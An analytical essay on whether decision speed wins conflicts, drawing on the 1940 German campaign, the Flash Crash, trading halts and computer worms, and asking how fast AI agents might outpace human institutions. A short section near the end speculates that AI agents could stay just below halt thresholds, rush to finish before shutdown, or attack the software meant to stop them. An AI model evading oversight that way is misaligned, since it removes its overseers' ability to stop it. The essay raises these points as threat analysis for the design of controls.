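Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and many military writers credit the victory to Germany's faster decisions. John Boyd, who devised the OODA loop, used the campaign as one of his main examples. Both sides had reserves, allies and some room to retreat, unlike players in a game of StarCraft. Any theory of fast decisions also has to explain why Germany failed when it tried much the same methods against the Soviet Union a year later.

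### Boyd's theory

Boyd flew the F-86 fighter in the Korean War. Its main opponent, the Soviet-built MiG-15, could climb faster and fly higher, yet American pilots claimed about ten victories for each loss. Boyd's explanation was that the F-86 had powered controls and a canopy with a better view, so its pilot could switch from one manoeuvre to the next sooner than the MiG pilot could. After a few switches, the MiG pilot would be answering a move that the American had already abandoned. (Historians who compared both sides' records found a much lower ratio, and many of the Americans had flown in the Second World War, so the aircraft deserves only part of the credit.)

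Boyd saw this pattern in fighter combat, Israel's 1976 rescue of hostages from Entebbe airport in Uganda, and the German attack of 1940, according to Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017). He concluded from these cases that a combatant should work at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, get inside the enemy's decision cycle. That means changing the situation before the enemy's response to the last change takes effect.

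In Boyd's theory, a small lead in speed could grow into a large one. The slower side's orders rest on old information, so they produce results that nobody intended. Its commanders then doubt their reports and one another, and they take even longer over the next decision. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) quotes Boyd's list of the stages, which starts with uncertainty and ends with panic and chaos. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (Price, 2023) adds that even the early stages harm an opponent, because doubt alone slows its thinking.

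Doubt slows orientation, the step in which people work out what their observations mean. Boyd called this step the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort. In slides reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Organic Design Keynote* (2026), he wrote that heritage, culture, experience and current events all shape orientation, which in turn shapes how people observe, decide and act. Two generals can therefore interpret the same report differently. According to the foreword to Boyd's collected lectures, *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), readers have turned his theory into advice to speed up, although he also wanted variety, harmony and initiative.

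According to *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022), critics also say that the theory adds little outside air combat and that no evidence could refute it. The second problem is serious, because an observer can blame almost any defeat on a slow cycle after the fact. A fair test has to look at when each side learned of events, decided and acted.

### From the Meuse to the Channel

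French and British commanders expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium. Instead, seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest further south, and had to cross the river Meuse to leave the forest.

| May 1940 | German advance | Allied response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The attack begins, and most of the armour enters the Ardennes | The best French and British armies move into Belgium |
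| 12 | Some of Erwin Rommel's men cross the Meuse at Houx before midnight | Senior commanders hear of it hours later |
| 13 | Infantry cross at Sedan after heavy bombing | Troops near Bulson panic and flee |
| 14 | Tanks cross at Sedan, and two armoured divisions turn west | A counterattack starts in the morning and fails; commanders put off a larger one |
| 15 | Tanks reach Montcornet | The larger counterattack begins late, with part of its force |
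| 17 | The leading corps halts on orders from above | Charles de Gaulle's new armoured division attacks and withdraws |
| 20 | Tanks reach the Channel | A new commander-in-chief reviews his predecessor's plan |

The tanks had now cut off the armies in Belgium. They had covered about 230 kilometres in a week, or 33 kilometres a day. In Germany's offensive of March 1918, the attackers gained at most about 65 kilometres in 16 days, roughly an eighth of that pace. French generals remembered 1918 and, as Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* explains, were sure that this breakthrough would also lose momentum and give them time to plug the gap.

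Apart from radios, equipment doesn't explain the French defeat. Weapons and Warfare's *The Fighting for Stonne* (2018) says the French had considerably more and better tanks but didn't know how to combine them. The German general Heinz Guderian had insisted on putting radios in tanks, which Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* counts as a decisive advantage in mobile warfare.

The French high command was quick to send reserves. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the front, began sending them towards Sedan on 11 May, two days before the Germans crossed the river there. According to Weapons and Warfare, their commander was General Flavigny, one of France's most experienced leaders of mechanised troops. But his armoured division spent much of 14 May getting into position and refuelling, and he then spread its tanks along a defensive line instead of attacking. A smaller force under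 General Lafontaine could have attacked on the night of 13 May, when the Germans across the river were nearly all infantry, but it waited until morning, by which time German tanks were crossing too.

A slower German attack would probably have failed. During planning, several senior German generals wanted to wait at the Meuse for the infantry and artillery and cross on the ninth or tenth day. Guderian crossed on the fourth. Had he crossed five days later, he would have found Flavigny's corps in place. Speed therefore seems to have decided the battle at Sedan, but the speed advantage that mattered was only about twofold.

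### Confusion at headquarters

Some of what happened on the French side fits Boyd's theory closely. The soldiers near Bulson fled because they heard that German tanks had reached them, hours before any had crossed the river. The rumour travelled up the chain of command. RallyPoint's *Dark Days of Spring* describes Georges in an armchair with his head in his hands, explaining that two divisions had run away and that tanks had reached Bulson. A colleague showed him on the map that France still had three intact armoured divisions nearby, but this did not convince him. Panics are common in war, and *Defeat and Division* (2022) argues that this one is not evidence that French soldiers lacked the will to fight. It was unusual because of its effect on the rest of the campaign.

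Other French mistakes predated the German advance. General Huntziger, whose army held Sedan, said on 7 May that he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, the French had assigned the sector only one division, a second-rate one made up largely of older reservists. When Huntziger heard on 13 May that forty German infantrymen had crossed the Meuse, he replied, according to Weapons and Warfare, that there would be just that number of prisoners. His error was a misjudgment made before the fighting started, not a result of fear or confusion, so the Germans' speed helped them exploit it but did not cause it.

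The same is true of the heights around Stonne, south of Sedan, where the French concentrated their reserves to guard the road into central France. Guderian had left one division to hold his southern flank and sent the other two west.

The fastest Allied response of the campaign was also the one that hurt the Allies most. Their armies entered Belgium within hours of the German attack on 10 May because commanders had settled the plan months earlier. Like the preset rule that disconnects a company's network, the plan saved decision time, but it was designed for a different attack. It sent the Allies' best troops further into the area that German forces were about to encircle.

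### The risk of being cut off

The German tanks had run far ahead of the infantry, and by 20 May they held a corridor only about 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, calls the plan a gamble, because Allied generals could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had recognised it sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes. *Blitzkrieg*, a New York Journal of Books review of a later history, says that the French could have disrupted or even stopped the advance several times if they had massed their tanks. Frieser (2013), in the official German history, *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, also argues that neither the German victory nor the French defeat was inevitable.

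German commanders knew the danger, and Guderian's superiors stopped him on 17 May because they feared for his southern flank. He offered to resign. On 21 May, about 70 British tanks attacked near Arras and briefly threw Rommel's division into disorder. Three days later, Hitler approved an order to halt short of Dunkirk, partly to let the infantry catch up. The halt helped the Allies evacuate about 338,000 soldiers by sea. France signed an armistice on 22 June, but Britain fought on behind the Channel, which German tanks could not cross.

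### The Soviet Union in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Its central army group reached Smolensk, about 630 kilometres from the border, in 24 days. It averaged 26 kilometres a day, not much slower than the German advance in France.

The Soviet command was probably more confused than the French had been. Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings, and on the first evening Moscow ordered armies that were already falling apart to attack. The Germans took around 300,000 prisoners near Minsk and claimed more than 600,000 near Kiev in September. On 3 July, Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, wrote in his diary that the campaign had been won within two weeks. On 11 August, he noted that Germany had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

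The Germans advanced 630 kilometres from the Soviet border, a distance that would have taken them from Sedan into Brittany, but they were still some 370 kilometres short of Moscow. Their supply trains could not run on the wider Soviet tracks until engineers had moved the rails, and their lorries were wearing out. The central army group made little further progress for two months, while Hitler sent much of its armour towards Kiev and Leningrad. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union called up about five million reservists and moved factories east by rail. Its armies counterattacked outside Moscow on 5 December.

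In the Soviet Union, speed again brought confusion and enormous losses, but no collapse. France had reached the point of no return in about a week, while the Soviet defenders had months to replace their losses. Other factors also helped them, including the winter and the brutality of the occupation, which gave people little reason to surrender. Still, the comparison counts against Boyd's stronger claim. A confused enemy may recover if it has enough space and people, so a fast attacker has to win before that happens.

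### Does AI understand what it is doing?

Critics who discuss AI in Boyd's terms mostly accept that it will be fast. They doubt that it will orient well.

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that a quick decision is not necessarily a good one. An army might complete its decision cycle so fast that its actions no longer fit what the enemy is doing, when it would have gained more by waiting for the right moment. He also doubts that a model of two duelling pilots fits a whole military, in which many connected cycles run at different speeds and one compromised observation can cause errors in the others. He cites a 2020 war game by the research organisation RAND in which machine decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines had difficulty responding to signals of restraint.

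Daniels is right that acting early can be a mistake, although Flavigny did not make that mistake on 14 May. But a fast decision-maker can also wait. A commander who needs one minute to decide can watch for the best moment and then act, while one who needs a day has to guess a day ahead when that moment will come. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) also point out in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that the situation may have changed by the time an army carries out its decision, and that a slower process may miss the chance to act altogether.

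Johnson makes the deeper objection that commanders need human intuition, empathy and experience to make sense of a war, because the enemy reacts and no two situations are alike. He argues that machines can't do this by learning patterns from past data, and that human judgement will therefore matter more as armies use more AI.

The French generals' decades of experience misled them in 1940. French pilots reported long German columns in the Ardennes, but senior officers did not believe that these were the main attack. An AI without the generals' memories of 1918 might have taken the reports more seriously, although one trained on the records of 1918 might have made the same mistake faster.

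Johnson published his article in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and it is no longer safe to assume that AI can speed up every step except orientation. Daniels himself mentions researchers who think AI could transform orientation by combining masses of information from different sources. Raska expects future systems to keep updating their picture of the situation and of the enemy's habits. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 trial was already more reliable than the staff, though the conditions favoured the tool. If AI can orient faster and better than people, Boyd's emphasis on orientation supports the view that AI has an advantage.

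Raska nevertheless warns of a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability reinterpret each event until nobody knows what happened. The rumour from Bulson was an early version of this, since Georges received other people's interpretation of an event that had not occurred. A machine could have taken seconds to check the rumour against the position of every known German unit, but if those positions had come from the same frightened soldiers, the check would only have made the rumour look better supported.

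White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an essay for the US Army War College, worries that armies are giving up orientation without noticing. He describes systems that go straight from prediction to action, firing when the software's confidence passes a level that humans chose beforehand. Ship defences such as Phalanx already work roughly like this against missiles. White fears that an enemy could feed such systems false signals to trigger a response that benefits it, much as the Germans drew the Allies into Belgium. His remedies include requiring near-certainty in a tense crisis, accepting less in urgent defence, and making restraint the automatic response when confidence is low.

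### Hyperwar

Others think armies will have little choice but to give machines control. In 2017, the retired general John Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain described "hyperwar", a conflict in which machines run almost the whole decision cycle and respond almost instantly. An army that waited for human approval would then face a new situation before it had approved a response to the old one.

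Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he said he expects machines to take over more kinds of fighting during the next few decades, until people resemble coaches on the sidelines. Warships have had automatic defences since at least the 1980s because people can't react to missiles in time. Competition could force even reluctant armies to make this change. Scharre recalls that Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how America would respond if its rivals built "Terminators" that made bad decisions, but faster.

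Scharre also suggests that the ability to coordinate large forces could be a bigger advantage than quick reactions. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because no commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, but software might coordinate 10,000 drones at once. In 1940, French reports and orders were delayed for hours as they passed between headquarters, and an army without those layers would avoid such delays.

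Faster decisions would have removed only part of the French delay. With instant decisions, Lafontaine would have attacked at night and Flavigny would not have scattered his tanks, which might have been enough to save Sedan. But the tanks would still have needed fuel, and the roads would still have been full of refugees and fleeing soldiers. AI agents are most likely to win through faster decisions alone in conflicts where little has to move, or where the things that move are as fast as missiles.

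### Weisiger's limits on speed

Weisiger accepts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, would decide faster than people, but he expects it to give an army only a limited advantage over a modern opponent.

His clearest example is nuclear weapons. A country that might lose a city to a single surviving missile would not attack another nuclear power's vital interests, however fast its AI was. It could still pursue smaller gains that nobody would fight a nuclear war over, such as a limited seizure of territory. The argument also depends on the attacker having something to lose, and AI agents acting on their own would have no cities to protect.

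Weisiger expects countermeasures to blunt any new advantage against opponents without nuclear weapons. Both sides in Ukraine answered drones with jamming and netting. The French also adapted when the Germans attacked again in June 1940. Their troops held villages and woods as strongpoints, even after tanks had passed them, and fought much better than they had in May. But France had already lost its best-equipped armies in the north, so the countermeasure came too late.

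Supply also limits a fast army. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that, according to Weisiger, an army built around AI could fight only as fast as it could replace its machines. The Germans reached this limit in the Soviet Union but not in France, where the campaign ended before their stocks ran out.

Firepower also forces armies to disperse, because any force that gathers for a breakthrough becomes a target. Scharre sees this in Ukraine, where drones reveal preparations for an assault and help keep the front from moving. The traffic jams in the Ardennes would have been an easy target for drones. A swarm might avoid the problem by attacking from several directions without gathering first, though no army has yet broken a well-prepared front this way. Defenders would have AI too, and Weisiger expects it to make well-supplied positions even harder to take.

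A quick victory may not achieve what the victor wanted. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then failed to impose the government they preferred. Weisiger thinks propaganda written by AI would not have helped, since people who suspected its source might have resisted harder. Speed helps little against resistance that lasts for years, unless the attacker does not need the population's cooperation.

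Weisiger considers cyber conflict the most plausible area for AI to outperform people by a wide margin. Even there, he does not expect AI to leave an enemy defenceless, because defenders can keep critical systems physically disconnected from other networks. But intruders in a connected network don't need fuel or bridges, and they don't have to gather in one place before they attack.

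## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the use of trading halts

By 2010, programs carried out many US share trades within thousandths of a second, while the people who ran exchanges and trading firms took minutes or hours to work out why prices were behaving strangely. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down 1,010 points for the day, or about 9 per cent, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). CME Group runs the Chicago futures exchange where the crash began.

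### A large order and sixteen fast traders

The exchange trades E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 pm New York time, a fund manager began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Traders were already nervous about Greek debt, and buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning.

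The US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), took almost five months to publish a full account. The times below come from the summary of their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces.

| Time (pm) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund manager's program starts selling |
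| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have just bought; the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade 27,000 contracts, largely with one another; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The fund manager's program finishes while the price is rising |
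| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their normal prices |

The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, at whatever price it could get. Within the previous year, the same firm had made a similar sale partly by hand and with attention to price, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes, roughly 15 times faster.

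High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell all day but hold very little at any moment, probably bought the first batch. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) identified 16 such accounts, which had made up about a third of E-mini trading volume over the previous three days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts. As they approached that limit, they started selling too, and contracts passed from one high-frequency trader to another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200.

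All this trading raised the volume, so the fund manager's program had to sell contracts faster to reach its 9 per cent, although few people other than the fast traders were buying. By 2:45, the remaining buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's total.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders had followed the same pattern as on the three days before. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. Some people in the industry doubted the official explanation, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, to make others expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty, but economists disagree about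 how much he contributed to the crash. The programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents.

### Five seconds without a trade

The exchange's software stops trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the E-mini's price more than six index points, about half a per cent, at once. During the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, traders could send, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then held an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to find a price for resuming trading.

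The five-second pause was too short for people to confer, but it gave slower programs, and people who had already decided to buy if prices fell far enough, time to place orders before trading resumed. The regulators thought these buyers had been unable or unwilling to step in while prices were moving so fast.

The sales by the fund manager's program are good evidence that the return of buyers ended the fall. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. After the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in less than six minutes, more than twice as fast, and the price still rose.

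Prices might have recovered without the pause, since a 5 per cent fall attracts bargain hunters. The shares of individual companies are a partial comparison, because no pause covered all the exchanges where they traded. Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy had set their trading programs to stop when prices moved too far. Staff then had to check whether the prices were real, how much risk the firm had taken on, and whether they had missed news of a disaster.

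Meanwhile, the exchanges kept matching sell orders with whatever bids were left. Some were placeholder bids of one cent, which firms had entered only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which normally cost about $40, briefly traded at one cent. The pauses at individual firms made the crash worse because they removed buyers without stopping sellers, whereas the pause in futures stopped everyone.

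After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 per cent above or below the 2:40 level. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were cancelled. Smaller price moves did not qualify, so an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. But the worst trades could still be reversed several hours after the sale, when people had had time to think.

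### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a software failure nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new code to only seven of the company's eight order-routing servers in late July 2012. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and customer orders on 1 August carried a marker that activated that program.

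The old program split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares traded and never retested the program, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them, which brought it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

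Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing when trading began. The company had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old program on those servers as well.

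Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but exceeding it did not stop the orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at that limit would have taken effect within about a second. Even an engineer told to disconnect the system first and investigate later might have disconnected it in five minutes, when the positions would have been about a ninth of their final size.

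Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved. Investors rescued the company with $400 million a few days later.

### Halts that need no human decision

US exchanges now have two sets of automatic circuit breakers, one of which covers individual companies' shares. For most large companies, software blocks trades more than 5 per cent above or below the average price over the previous five minutes. The band is wider for smaller companies and for some shares near the end of the day. If the lowest price that any seller will accept drops to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes. The same happens if the highest price that any buyer will pay rises to the top of the band and stays there. A one-cent trade in Accenture would now be impossible unless the bands failed.

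The other set covers the whole market. It has three thresholds, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The first two thresholds have no effect in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Nobody has to decide that a crash is under way, so the time to decide is zero, as it was for the company with the preset rule for disconnecting its network.

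The 7 per cent threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. It finished 12 per cent down on 16 March but never reached the 13 per cent threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm, though the exchanges had helped to design the system they were reviewing.

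A short pause can bring back buyers who were too slow to respond, but traders can't find out in that time how long a pandemic will last. After the Flash Crash, a committee that advised the regulators had similarly warned that the five-second pause could be too short after major news, although its members thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

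In June 2024, a fault in the software that published the price bands let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, which cost more than $600,000 each, trade at $185. The exchange halted trading and cancelled the mistaken trades. In April 2025, new US tariffs sent the S&P 500 down about 6 per cent in a day, just short of the first threshold for a market-wide halt.

### Selling before the doors close

Halts can also speed up the selling they are meant to stop. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, so they bear the risk of bad news until trading resumes. As the market falls towards the threshold that triggers a halt, some investors therefore sell early, and others will buy only at a lower price. This pushes the market closer to the threshold, which gives the remaining investors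 more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The economists then looked at E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading became heavier, prices swung more, and sharp falls became more likely. This fits the model, but bad news also makes prices swing and brings the market closer to a threshold, so some of the pattern would probably appear even without a magnet effect.

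China's experience looks like stronger evidence against circuit breakers. On the first trading day of 2016, it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Three days later, the market fell 5 per cent soon after opening, then passed the 7 per cent threshold about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators abolished the rule that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* reports that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information. Shares rose the next day, as the critics would expect, but by late January they had fallen roughly another 15 per cent without any circuit breaker.

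Chen doesn't argue for abolishing halts. In the model, they can make investors better or worse off, depending on how much of the trading is irrational speculation. Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting thresholds based on how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a fall in price. Chen saw no obvious disorder before the March 2020 halts and thinks the market would probably have managed without them. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when prices swing too much instead of when they reach a set level, which weakens the magnet effect in its model.

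Chen's objection largely doesn't apply to the five-second pause of 2010, because few investors would rush to sell to avoid such a short halt. Many might do so to avoid a halt lasting 15 minutes or the rest of the day. Depositors who expect a bank to freeze withdrawals have the same reason to rush.

### What a few microseconds earn

Fast traders also earn money on ordinary days through latency arbitrage, which means acting on a price change before others can. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, related shares and funds should cost more too, but offers to sell them at the old price remain on other exchanges for an instant. The first buyer to reach one of these offers gets a bargain, unless the seller cancels it first. Everyone sees the same news and knows how to respond, so the fastest usually wins.

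Most exchange data record only the orders that succeed, so they don't show who lost these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
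| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average profit per race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total per year, UK shares | about £60 million |
| Total per year, shares worldwide | about $5 billion (range $2.3 to $8.4 billion) |

The fastest firm in a trading race wins the whole prize even if it leads by only ten millionths of a second, and a larger lead wins nothing more. Firms therefore pay for microwave links and for computers next to the exchange to get slightly ahead of one another. The winner still loses money in about a fifth of races, measured against the price one second later.

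The races cost investors about 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. The worldwide total is roughly 0.005 per cent of the value of all listed shares, which was around $100 trillion in 2020. Slower investors still own most of those shares after years of losing nearly every race. Reacting quickly to public news doesn't help a trader predict what a company will earn next year, and slower traders can protect themselves by quoting slightly less generous prices.

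The global figure is an extrapolation from London and leaves out currencies, bonds and futures. It also reflects competition between several fast firms, whose measured profits come from reacting quickly to simple public signals, with almost no advantage in judgement. A single group of AI agents that was faster than everyone else would not have to spend its profits on staying ahead, and if the agents also understood companies better, they could earn far more than £2 at a time.

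### Taking away the reward for being first

Exchanges can reduce these profits by changing how they process orders, for example by adding a short, deliberate delay called a speed bump. The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX's software updates the prices of certain orders without this delay, so an outdated price can change before a fast trader's order reaches it. A delay applied equally to everything would not have this effect, because orders would still arrive in the same sequence.

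Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would trade against an existing offer, which gives the trader who made the offer time to cancel. The SEC rejected such a plan from the exchange operator Cboe in 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the plan was fair to all traders.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015. An exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them all at a single price. If two traders react to the same news, the faster one gains from the lead only when an auction takes place after the faster order arrives and before the slower one does:

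chance that the lead matters ≈ speed lead ÷ time between auctions

If auctions ran every tenth of a second, a trader's lead of ten millionths of a second over a rival would matter for about one piece of news in 10,000. The rest of the time, both orders would reach the same auction, and the traders would have to compete on price.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing latency arbitrage would lower the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Even so, few exchanges use batch auctions as their main way of trading. Taiwan's exchange, which had held one every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Firms that profit from latency arbitrage have good reason to oppose batch auctions.

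The same formula applies to institutions that might face AI agents, but the intervals would have to be much longer. If agents responded ten minutes sooner than people, an institution would need about 17 hours between decisions for that lead to matter only one time in 100. Some institutions already work this way. When a government invites sealed bids for a contract and opens them all after a month, a company that finishes its bid in a minute has no advantage over one that takes four weeks, unless it uses the extra time to improve the bid.

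### Who can stop the clock

Exchanges helped contain the Flash Crash because they own the market where trading happens, can halt everyone there at once, and can cancel trades afterward. When AI agents break into a company's network, the company has at most the first two of these powers, since it can't undo the theft of a file. An army fighting over a river crossing can't make its enemy pause for even five seconds.

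Payment networks come closer to having a stock exchange's controls, since a bank can block a suspicious transfer and sometimes reverse one. Companies that run AI agents on their own servers also come closer, since they could halt every copy there at once and restore damaged files from backups. But they could not halt copies running elsewhere or recall e-mails that the agents had already sent.

An automatic halt also needs a measurable trigger. Exchanges have a price that changes with every trade, and Knight had the size of an account. An institution may have no comparable number for sabotage or fraud. Even if it has one, an agent that knows the threshold could stay just below it. An agent that expected to be shut down might also hurry to finish before the shutdown, much as investors sell before a trading halt.

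The fast traders of 2010 wanted to make money on the exchange and had no reason to attack the software that could stop them. AI agents in a conflict with the exchange might attack that software first.

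## From the Slammer worm to AI-run intrusions

Nobody can halt the whole internet the way an exchange can halt its own market. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, keeps spreading until it runs out of vulnerable machines or thousands of separate organisations block it. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected more than 90 per cent of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes. It was 376 bytes of code and could not plan or learn, so it is a good test of what speed can achieve without intelligence.

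### Ten minutes in January 2003

Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes.

Each copy of the worm sent itself to internet addresses that it picked at random, and most of them had no vulnerable machine. The early rate of growth therefore depended on how many attempts each copy made and how many vulnerable machines there were to hit:

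doubling time ≈ 0.69 × possible addresses ÷ (attempts per second per copy × vulnerable machines)

The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy made about 4,000 attempts per second and counted about 75,000 infected machines. With these numbers, the formula gives a doubling time of 10 seconds, close to the measured 8.5. Their count missed some machines, which may explain part of the difference.

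The worm's growth slowed after about three minutes, when its copies were together making 55 million infection attempts per second and had filled many of the network connections they needed. If all 75,000 machines were infected by then, each averaged about 730 attempts per second, less than a fifth of the early rate. More and more of those attempts also hit machines that already had the worm.

An earlier worm, Code Red, took 37 minutes to double its number of infected machines in July 2001, about 260 times as long as Slammer. Code Red had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, while Slammer sent a single message and moved on. But Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines, nearly five times as many as the researchers counted for Slammer. Slammer's speed did not bring it more victims, because it could infect only machines that had the flaw it exploited.

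Within an hour, which was fast by human standards, many sites were blocking Slammer's messages, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocks relieved the congestion but protected almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. To limit the worm to about 1,000 machines, defenders would have had to block it everywhere within about 85 seconds. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop such a worm once it had started spreading.

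Microsoft had released a patch about six months before Slammer spread. The worm could not infect a patched machine, however many attempts it made.

The worm disrupted cash machines at Bank of America, led to cancelled flights, and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Most of this damage came from network congestion, since Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so owners could remove it by restarting the machine and prevent reinfection by installing the patch. Slammer spread much faster than defenders could respond, but few of them suffered permanent losses.

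A different author could have written a worm as fast as Slammer but far more harmful. Moore and colleagues point out that such a worm could have infected every vulnerable machine in ten minutes and then gone quiet. Defenders might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found some of the infected machines.

### WannaCry's off switch

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread in May 2017, caused losses that many victims could not undo. It encrypted victims' files and demanded payment to restore them. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

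Hours after the outbreak began, the British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm was trying to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infections and found that this stopped the worm from encrypting files, because it encrypted them only if the address didn't respond.

In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), an article on his website, Hutchins (MalwareTech) estimates that WannaCry reached 3 to 16 million machines and encrypted a couple of hundred thousand of them, or between 1 and 7 per cent. The kill switch didn't stop WannaCry from copying itself, and the worm still circulates today.

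A response that took hours was too slow to stop Slammer's spread, but it still helped against WannaCry because each machine saved from encryption was a loss avoided, and most of the machines at risk had not yet been encrypted. Hutchins was also lucky that the program included the check, since registering the address would otherwise have achieved nothing.

### What breakout and dwell times measure

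Unlike worm outbreaks, most serious intrusions happen in stages. An intruder gets into one machine, looks around, moves to others, and eventually steals or encrypts something. Security companies measure breakout time, from the intruder's first access to their movement onto a second system, and dwell time, from first access until somebody detects them.

The security software company CrowdStrike (2026) publishes average breakout times for intrusions by criminals. Business Standard gives CrowdStrike's figure for 2021. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, publishes dwell times, which Kutscher (2026) summarises in *M-Trends 2026*. Mandiant also measures how long one criminal group takes to hand a compromised network to another.

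| Measure | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
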